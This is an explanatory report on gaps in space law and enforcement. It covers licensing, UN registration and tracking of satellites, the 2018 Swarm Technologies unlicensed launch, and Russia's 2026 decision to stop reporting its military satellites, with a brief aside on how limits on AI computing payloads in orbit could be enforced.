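# Unauthorized and Unregistered Satellites and the Gaps in Space Enforcement

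## How states are supposed to know what is in orbit

A satellite is *unauthorized* if its operator launched or ran it without the national license it needed. It is *unregistered* if no state has made the legally required entry for it in the UN register, a public list of space objects that the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) compiles from states' reports. It is *uncatalogued* if it is missing from the public tracking catalogue, which the US Space Force builds from radar and telescope observations. UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023) counts almost 17,000 satellites launched since the space age began, 35 percent of them in the latest three years it covers.

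If someone put a satellite in orbit without telling anyone, it would most likely appear in the tracking catalogue, usually within hours or days, because that is the only record that doesn't depend on a report from the owner or the owner's government. The space treaties make a country liable for damage from any object launched from its territory, apparently even if its government knew nothing about the payload. Connecting a particular object to a particular state is harder, and most of the legal rules and procedures exist for that purpose.

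### The treaties

The founding text is the Outer Space Treaty, in force since October 1967, which UNOOSA's *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (2008) reprints with the four agreements that followed. Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including private ones. Companies and universities need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state. In most other industries, international law does not automatically hold a state responsible for what a private firm does. The treaty lets each state decide how to authorize and supervise, and it does not define which state is the appropriate one.

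Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by an object if the state launches it, procures its launch, or has territory or a facility that the launch uses. According to the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, the article does not explicitly require fault or refer to the responsibility in Article VI, so the text alone does not make clear how the two articles relate. Under Article VIII, the state that carries an object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space.

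The United Nations' *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) requires a launching state to pay compensation for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, whether or not it was careless. For damage to another state's satellite, it owes compensation only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. A victim must present the claim to a launching state, so a victim who cannot trace the object to a state has nobody to claim from. The deadline is normally a year after the damage or after the liable state is identified.

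The United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, in force since 1976 and known as the Registration Convention, supplies the two definitions on which the rest of the subject turns:

- A **launching State** is a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. One object can have several.
- The **State of registry** is the launching State that has entered the object in its own national registry. Where there are several launching States, they have to agree on one.

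NASBSat-1, a small Belarusian satellite for measuring radiation near Earth, flew on a Russian Soyuz rocket from Russia's Vostochny cosmodrome on December 28, 2025, according to the registration notice that the United Nations (2026) published. Both countries are launching States, so anyone harmed by the satellite could claim against either. But Belarus has jurisdiction and control over the satellite because it registered it.

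If no state registers an object, Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives no state jurisdiction and control over it. States are still responsible and liable under Articles VI and VII, but someone must first work out which states those are. The Registration Convention seems to have been written with this problem in mind. Under its own Article VI, states with tracking facilities are to help a party identify an object that has caused it damage or may be hazardous, when the register has not been enough to do so.

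The Convention binds only its parties. Other states can register space objects voluntarily under a 1961 General Assembly resolution, and UNOOSA lists Kenya, Malaysia, Monaco, the Philippines and Thailand among those that made their latest submissions under it.

### Five records

No single body keeps watch over everything in orbit. Five records, each with its own author and purpose, cover parts of the job.

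| Record | Who writes it | When | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National license | A regulator, space agency or minister | Before launch | The licensing authority, mostly on the applicant's documents |
| Launch manifest | The launch provider | Before launch | The provider, and in some states a launch regulator |
| ITU filing | A national government | Usually years before launch | The ITU, for conformity with radio rules |
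| UN register | The State of registry reports; UNOOSA records | Days to years after launch | UNOOSA, for channel and form |
| Tracking catalogue | The US Space Force | From hours after launch, then continuously | No outside authority, though other trackers can compare |

Most states try to meet their duty under Article VI by issuing *national licenses*. In the United States, a commercial operator needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for the satellite's use of radio, among other approvals. In other countries, a space agency, an aviation authority or a cabinet may make the decision. When UNOOSA surveyed officials about what they examine, they most often mentioned finances, insurance, safety and plans for avoiding debris. Some states exempt their defense and other government satellites from licensing.

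Nearly two-thirds of the survey's participants had national laws on space activities, and several of the rest were still drafting them. Supervision after launch can also be limited. One registration authority said it had no powers of inspection or verification and was not responsible for the accuracy of the information operators gave it. Another routinely followed the media and other open sources to track its own country's launches. The survey relied on anonymous self-reporting by 46 states and the European Space Agency, and neither Russia nor China took part, so it is less informative about secretive regulators than about cooperative ones.

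The *launch manifest* is the provider's list of what is on the rocket. A provider has to know each payload's mass and dimensions to mount and release it, so a satellite's owner can skip a license or a registration more easily than keep the satellite off the manifest. But the space treaties do not require a provider to publish the list or send it to the UN, and a military launcher can keep it secret. Commercial providers have reason to care about the paperwork because their own state may become liable. UNOOSA found that some refuse to launch until the customer's government has settled who will be State of registry. In one shared launch of several small satellites, the registering state gave the provider a written commitment.

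An *ITU filing* goes to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that records states' claims to satellite frequencies and their associated orbits. Governments file on behalf of their operators, often years ahead. The ITU checks whether the proposed use fits its radio rules but does not inspect any spacecraft. A filing can exist without a satellite, and an object that never transmits by radio doesn't need a filing. Filings serve as a control mainly indirectly, because some licensing authorities ask applicants to prove that they have a frequency allocation.

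The Registration Convention requires states to submit data to the *UN register* "as soon as practicable", which UNOOSA reports can mean days, weeks, months or even years. Belarus was quick, sending its note on NASBSat-1 and a sister satellite on January 15, 2026, and the data entered the register the next day. The public notice is dated March 2, according to its Russian text, *Информация, представляемая в соответствии с Конвенцией о регистрации объектов* (2026). Publication can lag well behind submission. UNOOSA's web page *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* listed 24 submissions still in processing on February 23, 2026.

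UNOOSA makes limited checks on the submissions it receives. It confirms that each one came through a state's permanent mission to the UN or an international organization's headquarters, and it turns away companies and universities that write in directly. It then looks for technical errors in the data, an incorrect legal basis, and conflicts over which launching State should register the satellite. Its published procedure has no step for verifying a satellite's stated function or for finding satellites that a state has left out.

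The *tracking catalogue*, by contrast, starts with the object. On February 5, 2026, a Soyuz launched nine satellites for the Russian Ministry of Defense from the Plesetsk cosmodrome. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the US Space Force catalogued a first object from the launch that day, in an orbit of 487 by 512 kilometers. Within four days it had listed all nine but named only one.

The five records are less independent than they look. The Space Force nominally assigns the international designators that most states copy into their UN registrations, and some officials told UNOOSA that waiting for a designator had delayed their submissions. A misidentification in the catalogue could therefore be copied into the register, and the matching entries might be mistaken for confirmation.

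### Three kinds of missing satellite

Because different bodies write the records at different times, a satellite can be absent from one and present in the others.

The best-known unauthorized satellites are the four that the American company Swarm Technologies launched in January 2018 without FCC approval. The US military catalogued them anyway. The missing license didn't prevent registration either, because the duty to register under the Convention arises from the launch, whether or not the satellite is licensed.

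Kosmos-2600, one of the nine satellites on the February 2026 Soyuz, is authorized and catalogued but unregistered. The Russian state launched it for its own military, and it is the object the Space Force had named within four days. But Russia's report to the UN for that month lists only a weather satellite, Elektro-L No. 5. According to *Russia Ends 60-Year Practice of Reporting Military Satellites to UN* (2026), an article from the Ukrainian defense news outlet Militarnyi, Kosmos-2600 was the first satellite Russia left out under its new policy of not reporting military spacecraft.

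Clear examples of uncatalogued satellites are harder to find, because an object that nobody has observed tends to leave little evidence. Classified American satellites come close. The US government authorizes them and generally registers them with the UN, but the public catalogue lists their names without their orbits, so readers cannot use it to find them. A satellite too small or faint for the sensors could in principle be a clearer example, because its owner could hold a license and its state could register it using the owner's figures for the orbit, without any outside observer having seen it.

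### Four questions

News reports about "secret" satellites often run together four questions that need different evidence:

1. Is the object there?
2. Whose is it?
3. What does it do?
4. What follows if someone has broken a rule?

Kosmos-2600 is in the catalogue, so states know it is in orbit. They also know whose it is, because the Russian military launched it from a Russian cosmodrome and there is no other plausible owner. When a commercial rocket carries dozens of customers' satellites, working out which object belongs to whom could take much longer.

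Russia's silence mainly affects the third. 林 (2026) reports in *俄羅斯終止向聯合國通報軍用衛星 撕毀半世紀太空公約* that the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who keeps his own records of space launches, expects trackers to keep following the unreported satellites, but expects outsiders to lose access to the satellites' official names, purposes and missions. Little information about purpose will probably be lost. When Russia registered Cosmos-2581 a year earlier, the notice that the United Nations (2025) published gave its function only as assignments for the Ministry of Defense. For anyone who later needs to prove ownership, it matters more that there will be no official statement that a given object is Russian, with its name and orbit.

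The Registration Convention has no penalty clause and sets up no court. The Liability Convention provides for a claims commission, but only to settle compensation for damage, so no state can bring a claim under it over a satellite that is unregistered but has caused no damage.

These distinctions matter more when the hardware in orbit is a computing payload, meaning processors whose main purpose is to run programs, including AI models. Suppose states agreed to limit how much computing anyone could use for AI, or how many digital minds (programs that might have experiences of their own) could run at once. They could enforce such a limit only where inspectors could find the hardware and assign it to a state willing to act. Inspectors can assign a data center on Earth to the state whose territory it stands on, but the Outer Space Treaty rules out national territory in orbit, so they would have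 to rely on the records and the registry. The Registration Convention requires states to report a satellite's "general function" but not its processing power. Inspectors may learn more from license applications, since some states require a description of the payload and its performance, but only if the operator applied for a license and described the payload truthfully.

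## The 2018 Swarm launch and the limits of national licensing

In April 2017, Swarm Technologies asked the FCC for permission to fly four very small satellites and told the agency which rocket would carry them. The FCC refused in December, but the company launched them anyway in January 2018. When Nextgov's *Launching Rogue Satellites Into Space Was a ‘Mistake’* (2018) was published that September, there was no known earlier case of an American company putting a commercial satellite into orbit without federal permission.

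Before the launch, the FCC knew the operator, the satellites' dimensions, the intended orbit and the launcher, which is most of what a licensing system is meant to find out. It had also made a decision, but the satellites were launched anyway.

### From application to settlement

Sara Spangelo, an aerospace engineer who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and at Google, founded Swarm in California in 2016 with another engineer. They planned a network of at least 100 satellites to relay short messages from devices such as farm sensors. Their four prototypes, called SpaceBEEs, each measured 10 by 10 by 2.8 centimeters and weighed 280 to 380 grams, according to Swarm Technologies' *Narrative Exhibit & Table of Contents* (2018), a later filing with the FCC. Stacked, they took up roughly the space of one standard cubesat, a 10-centimeter cube.

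The FCC took about eight months to decide on the application. By August 2017 its staff had questions about Swarm's debris assessment, which Scheffler (2017) answered for the company in *Request for Info*, with details that included the exact dimensions of the antennas. Anthony Serafini, the head of the FCC's experimental licensing branch, refused the application. *Launch of “SpaceBEEs” Unauthorized, FCC Tells California Technology Developer*, from the American amateur-radio association ARRL, quotes the reasoning. The satellites measured less than 10 centimeters in one dimension, which made them too small for the US military's tracking network to detect routinely. Swarm had added reflectors to strengthen the radar echo, but they worked only in a band that a small part of the network used. If a SpaceBEE came close to a working satellite, the other operator might not be able to tell whether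 to move out of the way. Later tracking data were more favorable to Swarm, but the FCC did not have them when it made its decision.

The FCC dismissed the application without prejudice, so Swarm could apply again, and it soon did. In its *Exhibit A Application Narrative* (2018), dated January 7, Swarm Technologies requested permission to fly four full-size cubesats with the launch company Rocket Lab that March and called them "the initial experimental space deployment". By then, Teslarati reports, the four smaller satellites were already on the rocket in India. The phrase may be left over from the 2017 application, but the narrative did not disclose that Swarm's first launch was five days away.

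India's PSLV-C40 rocket launched on January 12, 2018, carrying the SpaceBEEs and dozens of other small satellites. The Indian space agency, ISRO, described the SpaceBEEs as American communications satellites and named no operator, according to *FCC Accuses Stealthy Startup of Launching Rogue Satellites* (Harris, 2018), the article that made the case public. The SpaceBEEs then began exchanging signals with Swarm's ground stations in Georgia. The FCC, unaware of this, approved the application for the larger satellites in February, according to *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2019), a newsletter from the law firm Pillsbury.

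On March 7, in *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*, Serafini (2018) told the company by email that the FCC was suspending the new approval while it assessed an "apparent unauthorized launch and operation of four satellites". Harris published two days later.

The main official account is the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), the order that closed the investigation that December. The Commission wrote that Swarm admitted the launch only after the Commission had discovered it, but did not explain how it made the discovery. It could have done so without a secret source, because ISRO had published the satellites' names and the FCC's own files connected Swarm with the type of rocket that launched them. The tracking catalogue also eventually listed the four objects, under the numbers 43139 to 43142. It seems that for two months nobody had the job of comparing these records.

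Investigators also found that Swarm had run radio tests between weather balloons and the ground, and had tested satellite and ground-station equipment, without permission. The FCC cited sections 301 and 302 of the Communications Act, which deal with radio transmission and radio equipment, along with four of its own rules.

In the settlement, Swarm admitted the violations, agreed to pay a $900,000 civil penalty and accepted a five-year compliance plan. It had to appoint a compliance director and, for three years, tell the FCC before each launch which rocket it would use, where the launch would take place and which company was arranging it, according to the Space.com article *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*. The space blog Behind the Black's *FCC fines company $900K for unapproved satellite launch* gives the reporting schedule. One report was due within five days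 of Swarm buying a place on a rocket, or within 45 days of the flight. Others were due when the satellites shipped, when technicians fitted them to the rocket, and around the time of launch.

Those reports cover the period between a licensing decision and liftoff, when the FCC had lost track of the SpaceBEEs, but the requirement applied only to Swarm. The FCC also decided not to hold a hearing on whether the company was fit to hold licenses. That decision probably mattered more to Swarm than the money, since it could not build its network without licenses.

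### Who could have stopped the launch

Swarm had the clearest duty, because American rules required it to get a license before deploying or operating the satellites. Spangelo told Nextgov that she had meant to wait for approval. Asked why she did not call off the launch after the refusal, she said that other companies had received licenses after launching and that she still hoped to do the same. An FCC spokesman offered to check that claim but had no answer by the time the article was published.

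The timing made it harder to back out. According to Swarm's filing, the company delivered the satellites to its launch broker one month before the flight, so the handover and the refusal came at about the same time. By this stage, many cubesats are already in their deployers and some are on the rocket, according to *Trespassing on the Final Frontier* (Braun and Sims, 2018), a paper from the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space. Removing them can delay the launch or lead the launch provider to charge penalties. Braun and Sims wanted the FCC to give applicants an early, rough review so that a serious objection would not arrive in the last month. That seems sensible, but it would help only companies that intended to comply with the FCC's decision.

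The broker was Spaceflight, a Seattle company that buys room on rockets and divides it among small customers. Quartz's *An unauthorized satellite launch in India threatens US regulatory reform in space* reported that Spaceflight connected Swarm with Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, and then integrated the satellites onto the rocket. Its staff therefore had a good opportunity to ask for the license, but they apparently did not insist on seeing one. GeekWire (2018) reports that Spaceflight did not know about the refusal and said it had been up to Swarm to disclose it. The Space Review's *Unlicensed swarms in space* (2018) quotes Spaceflight's president, Curt Blake, as saying he had "always assumed that people wouldn't launch something if they couldn't get those approvals".

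Spaceflight then changed its practice. Blake said that a missing license would trigger a warning about 30 days before launch, when the satellite goes into its deployer, and that an unlicensed satellite would not go onto the rocket. If Spaceflight had enforced that rule in December 2017, the SpaceBEEs would almost certainly have been kept off the rocket. However, the rule is a company policy, and a customer can use a broker with a looser one.

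The Indian launch provider had no legal obligation to check whether an American satellite was licensed in the United States, according to Braun and Sims. They also think such a duty would be impractical, because a shared rocket can carry satellites from many countries, each with several agencies and its own rules. India had a reason to care, though, because as a launching State it could face claims for damage. Some launch companies do check voluntarily. Peter Beck, the head of Rocket Lab, said after the news broke that his company would not launch spacecraft without the relevant approvals.

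The FCC had refused the application but had no routine for making sure that the people loading the rocket knew. Spaceflight, the launch broker, was unaware of the refusal, which suggests that nobody at the agency had told it. The Space.com article *FCC Issues Warning in Wake of Swarm's Unauthorized Launch* reported that in April 2018 the FCC issued an advisory warning satellite owners of penalties and telling launch providers to be ready to remove unauthorized spacecraft from their rockets. An Indian government launch provider could treat this as advice, because the FCC has no power over it.

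Three other US agencies, NASA, the Navy and the National Science Foundation, had given Swarm contracts, apparently without knowing about the FCC's refusal, and some of the money came two months after the launch, according to Via Satellite's *Government Agencies Need to be in Sync to Avoid Another Unauthorized Launch* (2018). A Navy laboratory had also developed the satellites' radar reflectors. None of the three agencies licenses commercial satellites, and each could reasonably have assumed that the FCC was handling the matter. The military trackers could also have noticed something, but their job was to record where objects were. The Space Review argued for better links between the agencies that collect data on orbiting objects and those that issue licenses.

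### Why the FCC had a say at all

The FCC refused to license the SpaceBEEs because of the collision risk, an unusual concern for an agency that regulates telephones and broadcasting. Its authority comes from the Communications Act. Almost every satellite has to use radio, so the agency can attach conditions to the radio license. In 2004 it concluded that the Act also let it adopt rules on orbital debris, as a later article in The Space Review explained. The FCC examines radio use and debris together for commercial satellites, whereas NASA and the Defense Department send the paperwork for their own missions through separate offices.

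Braun and Sims pointed out that a satellite that neither sends nor receives radio signals needs no FCC license, so under the 2018 rules its debris plan would have gone unreviewed. Their examples were art projects and targets for calibrating telescopes. They also thought that a company could launch a satellite that had been refused authorization, never command it, and technically break no policy. The FCC's order makes this doubtful, because the Commission treated unauthorized deployment as a violation alongside unauthorized operation. But Swarm had done both and then settled, so the case did not test whether deploying a silent satellite would be a violation on its own.

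According to the same paper, no published American debris guideline set a standard for trackability, which may be why Swarm did not expect the refusal. In 2020, the FCC adopted rules that presume a satellite in low orbit is trackable if its smallest dimension is at least 10 centimeters.

An FCC application describes a satellite's signals in detail but includes very little about what else the satellite can do. Swarm Technologies' *Application for Authority to Launch and Operate a Non-Voice, Non-Geostationary Lower Earth* (2018), its request for a full commercial network, gives the strength of the signal reaching the ground to a tenth of a decibel, at several altitudes and angles. Its list of subsystems includes "Flight Computer", "Onboard processor" and "Memory" but doesn't indicate how powerful they are. A regulator looking for a computing payload would learn more from the size of the solar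 panels, if the applicant gave it. The FCC approved the network in its *Memorandum Opinion, Order and Authorization* (2019), with conditions on frequencies, interference, the number of satellites and how many might fail early, but none on what the satellites may compute.

Two other agencies cover part of what the FCC leaves out. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, licenses private remote sensing, which is the use of cameras and other instruments to observe Earth. Even a company as large as SpaceX had a licensing problem with NOAA in 2018, though Jeff Foust, a columnist for the trade publication SpaceNews, did not expect it to do the company lasting harm.

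The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, comes closest to reviewing whatever the FCC and NOAA do not already regulate. It considers whether a payload would endanger public safety, national security, foreign policy interests or the country's international obligations. It could presumably ask what a large computing payload was for, although none of its tests concerns processing power.

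The FAA normally conducts this review when it licenses a launch, but an Indian government rocket launched from India needs no FAA license. If an American company used such a rocket to launch a payload with no radio or camera, there might be no US agency with a clear duty to examine what the payload would do in orbit. Braun and Sims suggested that the United States consider requiring proof of approval before a satellite leaves the country for a foreign launch, which would close this route for American-built satellites.

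U.S. policymakers have long discussed giving the leftover cases to one office. In 2018 the Trump administration wanted the Commerce Department to become a "one-stop shop" for commercial space licenses. Blake objected that an office charged with promoting an industry should not also regulate it, and he preferred the FAA. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to propose a process for authorizing missions that existing rules do not clearly cover. A computing satellite would naturally fall under that process, but Congress would still have to pass a law to give the department a new legal power to refuse a payload.

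### Whether the system worked

The Swarm affair arguably ended as it should have. The FCC identified the operator within two months, ordered it to stop transmitting and suspended its next mission. In August 2018 it let Swarm turn the satellites back on, but only to collect orbital and tracking data. Nobody reported a collision. Swarm admitted what it had done, paid a penalty and, according to the FCC, followed the rules from the start of the investigation onward.

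But requiring a license before launch is meant to keep unapproved satellites out of orbit, and here it failed. The SpaceBEEs had no engines, and the FCC had no means of bringing them down. Swarm estimated that they would stay in orbit for four and a half to five years, regardless of what the company agreed to with the FCC. If the FCC had been right that the satellites would be hard to track, the penalty would not have protected other operators' satellites in their path.

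The quick identification is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Swarm had already given its name, its satellites and its rocket to the FCC, which later investigated it. If the operator had never applied, the FCC would have had only four American objects on an Indian launch list, with no company named, and would have had to ask Spaceflight or ISRO whose they were. They would probably have answered, but it is hard to say how long the search would have taken with a launcher less willing to help.

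The FCC also had more leverage over Swarm than it would have over some other operators, because Swarm wanted to sell a service in the United States and needed permission for every satellite in its network. A company that wanted only one satellite and had no American customers would have had much less to lose. The case therefore shows a gap in prevention, but it provides little evidence of how the system would handle an operator that was trying to hide, because Swarm was at most keeping quiet.

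Swarm first built full-size cubesats, as the FCC wanted. The agency approved three in September 2018, and they flew on a SpaceX rocket on December 3, in a shared launch organized by Spaceflight. The FCC released its order on December 20. The next day, Swarm applied to fly 150 satellites measuring 11 by 11 by 2.8 centimeters, returning to almost exactly the size the FCC had refused.

The main change was that Swarm could now submit radar measurements of the quarter-size satellites already in orbit, taken by LeoLabs, a private tracking company. Swarm argued in its application that the military network could track them about as precisely as standard cubesats. Each new satellite would carry four radar reflectors, report its GPS position, and switch itself off unless it received a signal from the ground every 48 hours.

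The FCC granted Swarm's application in October 2019. ORBCOMM, a competitor, had objected over frequencies, and SpaceX had argued that Swarm understated the debris risk and the danger to the International Space Station. The FCC rejected ORBCOMM's petition and found that Swarm had adequately addressed SpaceX's concerns. In explaining its decision, the FCC did not revisit its 2017 objection that satellites of this size were too small to track. It limited Swarm to 600 satellites over the life of the license, including replacements, and required a report if more than 10 percent failed before their planned end of life.

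The measurements that helped Swarm get its license came from satellites it had no right to launch, which is a difficulty for the view that the system worked. But the violation probably wasn't necessary to the company's success. In its January 2018 application, Swarm proposed to test the same kind of reflector on full-size cubesats, which the network could track even without reflectors. Swarm could have gathered much of its evidence that way, with permission, a few months later.

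### Other unlicensed flights

In presentation slides available from UNOOSA, the FCC lists three recent enforcement cases involving satellites: Swarm in 2018, the defense contractor L3Harris in 2019 and the television company DISH in 2023. It groups L3Harris with Swarm, which suggests their violations were similar.

Unlike Swarm, DISH had a license for its satellite, EchoStar-7, which it launched in 2002. It broke the license's terms at the end of the satellite's life by leaving it in a lower disposal orbit than required. DISH admitted liability and paid $150,000.

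That leaves one certain case of an American commercial satellite flown without a license and one probable one, which came to light within about two years of each other. The list is a poor basis for estimating how rare such flights are, because it covers only cases that one country's regulator noticed, pursued and settled. It would also leave out any company that launched first and received its license afterward, and Spangelo said there had been some.

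## What the UN register contains, omits and is refused

Governments use the UN register to tell each other what they have launched, while a license is between an operator and its own government. UNOOSA, which keeps the register, cannot inspect satellites or punish states, yet it estimates that states have registered about 85 percent of all spacecraft ever launched. Most of the rest seem to be missing because of mistakes, delays and disagreements over which state should register them. Russia's refusal in 2026 to report its military satellites is different because a major space power has made the omission a policy and told the UN so.

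### What a state has to report

Article IV of the United Nations convention on registration requires the State of registry to send five items for each object on its registry:

1. the launching State or States
2. a designator or registration number
3. the date and place of launch
4. four figures describing the orbit: period, inclination, apogee and perigee
5. the object's general function

Apogee and perigee are the highest and lowest points of the orbit, inclination is its tilt relative to the equator, and the period is the time the satellite takes to go around once. These figures give the size, shape and tilt of an orbit, but not where the satellite is on it at a given moment, so an astronomer could not use them to aim a telescope. Perek (1998), in *The 1976 Registration Convention*, noted that they are obsolete after every maneuver and that natural forces gradually change the orbit even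 without one.

The state should also report when a registered object has left orbit, and it may add other information. Article IV does not require the state to report the satellite's mass, its manufacturer, the company that owns it or the equipment on board.

The data are due "as soon as practicable", which sets no deadline. Perek found that governments took between about a month and more than a year, and thought "as soon as convenient" would describe this better. They could be much faster when a satellite was about to fall. On February 7, 1983, the Soviet Union informed the UN that Cosmos 1402 had ceased to exist earlier that day. In *Critical issues related to registration of space objects* (2018), Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell counted some 140 satellites that states had registered ten or more years late. One secret American satellite, USA 72, took 24 years to register. The three writers think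 "as soon as practicable" should now mean within hours or days. Registering satellites that quickly would be technically easy, but the Convention doesn't oblige states to read the phrase that way.

### One entry, and what it reveals

Russia launched the military satellite Cosmos-2588 on May 23, 2025, and reported it six weeks later. The whole entry, from the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2025), fits in a few lines:

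| Item | What Russia reported |
|---|---|
| Registration number | 3803-2025-006 |
| Name | Cosmos-2588 |
| Date of launch | May 23, 2025 |
| Apogee | 189.008 km |
| Perigee | 49.104 km |
| Inclination | 69.00 degrees |
| Period | 86.72 minutes |
| General function | "Assignments on behalf of the Ministry of Defence of the Russian Federation" |

The stated function identifies the customer but not what the satellite does. The satellite could take photographs, relay messages, listen to radio signals or follow other satellites. Russia also left the form's fields for the rocket and launch site blank, although Article IV requires the place of launch.

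Cosmos-2588 cannot have stayed in the orbit that Russia reported. The reported perigee, or lowest point, is 49 kilometers, where the air is thick enough to bring a satellite down before it completes one orbit. The figure is probably not a typing error, because the reported period is correct for an orbit of that size. Russia may have reported the path on which the main rocket released its upper stage, before that stage carried the satellite to its real orbit. The United Nations notice for March 2025 lists similarly low perigees, between 34 and 82 kilometers, for the four military satellites Russia launched that month.

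Russia used to report more. The UN entry for Meridian, a military satellite launched in December 2006, has almost the same phrase about the Ministry of Defence, but it also gives the rocket, the launch site and a real working orbit of 1,008 by 39,818 kilometers. Anyone familiar with orbits could guess the satellite's likely uses from that. A satellite on such a long ellipse spends most of each 12-hour circuit high over one hemisphere, which suits communications or missile warning but not detailed photography.

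The Convention makes this kind of evasion easy because it does not specify when the reported orbit must apply. According to Jakhu and colleagues, the United States registered its secret satellite USA 197 with an orbit it occupied for only a few hours, while still attached to its rocket. In 2018, they described this as standard American practice for classified payloads and knew of no other state that did it. Russia's 2025 entries look much the same.

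"General function" has been called the most abused requirement in the Registration Convention. The United States described a photographic reconnaissance satellite launched in August 2013 as serving practical purposes "such as weather or communications". The Soviet Union said its military satellites were investigating the upper atmosphere and outer space. China registered its reconnaissance satellite Yaogan 19 as "remote sensing", which is accurate but incomplete. France was more open and registered its Elisa satellites as listening devices. A state could register a computing payload under the American wording without stating anything false.

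UNOOSA does not correct any of this. It checks that a submission came through the right channel and in the right form. According to a footnote in the Russian notices, the UN reproduced the data as it received them. When North Korea reported in January 2013 that its new satellite was for surveying crops, forests and natural disasters, the UN apparently recorded the description without further inquiry, although the launch may have been illegal under Security Council resolutions. Jakhu and colleagues think the UN was still right to register the satellite, because it was in orbit and registration does not make a launch lawful.

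Entries in the register are often uninformative, but only occasionally wrong. Some American military satellites were listed with orbits that seemed to be in nautical miles under a heading of kilometers, and others with altitudes that still included the radius of the Earth. In one case the United States registered a spent rocket stage under the name of a payload that technicians had removed before launch. Still, for most registered satellites the reported orbit agreed very well with American tracking data.

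### How complete the register is

The published estimates of completeness fall over time:

| Launches covered | What the figure counts | Share registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1976 to October 1986 | 1,474 functional objects | 97.6% | UN report, cited by Perek |
| November 1986 to December 1996 | 1,297 functional objects | 94.5% | Perek |
| 1957 to the end of 2016 | 7,575 payloads | 93.8% | Jakhu and colleagues |
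| All launches to date | Satellites, probes, landers, crewed craft and space station parts; no total given | About 85% | UNOOSA, 2026 |

These numbers can't be read as a trend because they measure different things. The first two each cover about ten years of launches, while the last two go back to the start of the space age. Perek's list of missing objects includes only those in Earth orbit, but the later counts also include deep-space missions. UNOOSA gives no total or cutoff date for its 85 percent figure, so nobody can recalculate it.

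The share of satellites found in the register also depends on when someone counts, because states register late. In July 2017, Jakhu and colleagues could find registrations for only 15 percent of the payloads launched in 2016. That December, UNOOSA added recent American, Russian and Chinese data to its database, and the share rose above 70 percent. Most of the missing registrations had been late rather than withheld. A study that includes very recent launches therefore makes states look worse than one that stops a few years earlier.

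Some of the decline is probably real. Perek compared periods on a consistent basis, found that the unregistered share had grown over 20 years, and called the increase "alarming". A rough calculation also suggests a decline for recent launches. If the 85 percent applies to the almost 17,000 satellites that UNOOSA had counted by 2023, and includes the 7,106 registrations that Jakhu and colleagues found, then states had registered about 78 percent of the satellites launched after 2016. A larger total would raise that figure somewhat. The other 22 percent or so includes an unknown number of satellites whose registration is merely late.

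Registrations have also grown. States registered a record 2,636 satellites in 2025, according to UNOOSA's summary of its annual report, which the website Gondola reposted. The summary lists over 315 rocket launches that year but gives no total for the satellites they carried, which was very likely higher than 2,636. SpaceX launched about 1,400 satellites for its Starlink internet network in the first half of 2026, counting only the flights for which RussianSpaceWeb's launch log (2026) gives a number. If its pace was similar in 2025, SpaceX would have launched about as many Starlink satellites that year as all states registered in total.

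Dividing 2,636 by even an exact launch count would not give a completeness rate, because some of the satellites that states registered in 2025 were launched in earlier years, and many launched in 2025 will be registered later.

### The processing backlog

Part of the delay occurs at the UN. A state's diplomatic mission sends a note, UNOOSA enters the data in the register, and the UN then edits, translates and publishes a document. For Russia's launches of March 2025, the note is dated April 25, the data went into the register on April 30, and the public document is dated September 10. For the May launches, the document followed the note in under three weeks. The UN did not issue another Russian note, dated January 31, 2025, as a document until December 4.

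The first section mentioned 24 submissions still being processed in February 2026. UNOOSA's *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2026), from about the same time, lists 28 submissions under the Convention, 25 of which UNOOSA had marked as unfinished. They came from countries including Germany, Morocco, Japan and the United States, so a dispute with any one government is unlikely to be the cause.

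An outsider who finds no public document for a satellite cannot conclude that its state failed to report it, because the state's note may be in Vienna awaiting publication. UNOOSA created an online index in 2001 partly so that states could see which objects remained unregistered. In February 2026 the index was unavailable because of changes to the office's computer systems, so anyone checking a satellite had to work through the individual documents.

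### Why 469 satellites were missing

The best evidence on the reasons comes from Jonathan McDowell, the astronomer whose launch records the first section mentioned. With Jakhu and Jasani, two specialists in space law and security, McDowell compared tracking data and other sources with the UN's documents and found that 469 of the 7,575 payloads launched by the end of 2016 were unregistered. The table *Unregistered Satellites* sorts them by probable cause:

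| Probable reason | Satellites | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | 140 | 30% | 21 American satellites from September and December 2013 |
| State considered the object out of scope | 87 | 19% | 43 instrument packages and small subsatellites |
| Dispute over who should register | 76 | 16% | 42 satellites of Intelsat and Inmarsat |
| State outside the system | 66 | 14% | Satellites of Taiwan, Vietnam and Iran |
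| Late filing | 63 | 13% | 21 Chinese and 15 Israeli satellites |
| Probably deliberate omission | 20 | 4% | Two Soviet space weapons tests in 1966 |
| Intermittent filing, no known reason | 17 | 4% | Seven Italian satellites |

Most omissions in the largest group are clerical errors. The United States apparently forgot to register two months of launches in 2013, and the European Space Agency forgot to register everything it launched in 2011 and 2012. The Soviet Union omitted or lost one document in 1970, which accounts for 11 more. Another 31 are small Chinese satellites, but these omissions may not be accidental, since China has repeatedly left out its small satellites and may be making little effort to register them.

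Even an accidental omission from the register can matter if the satellite is involved in a collision. Iridium 33, the American communications satellite that collided with a dead Russian one in 2009, is on the list of accidental omissions. Perek had already pointed out in 1998 that the working satellite in an earlier collision was unregistered at the time.

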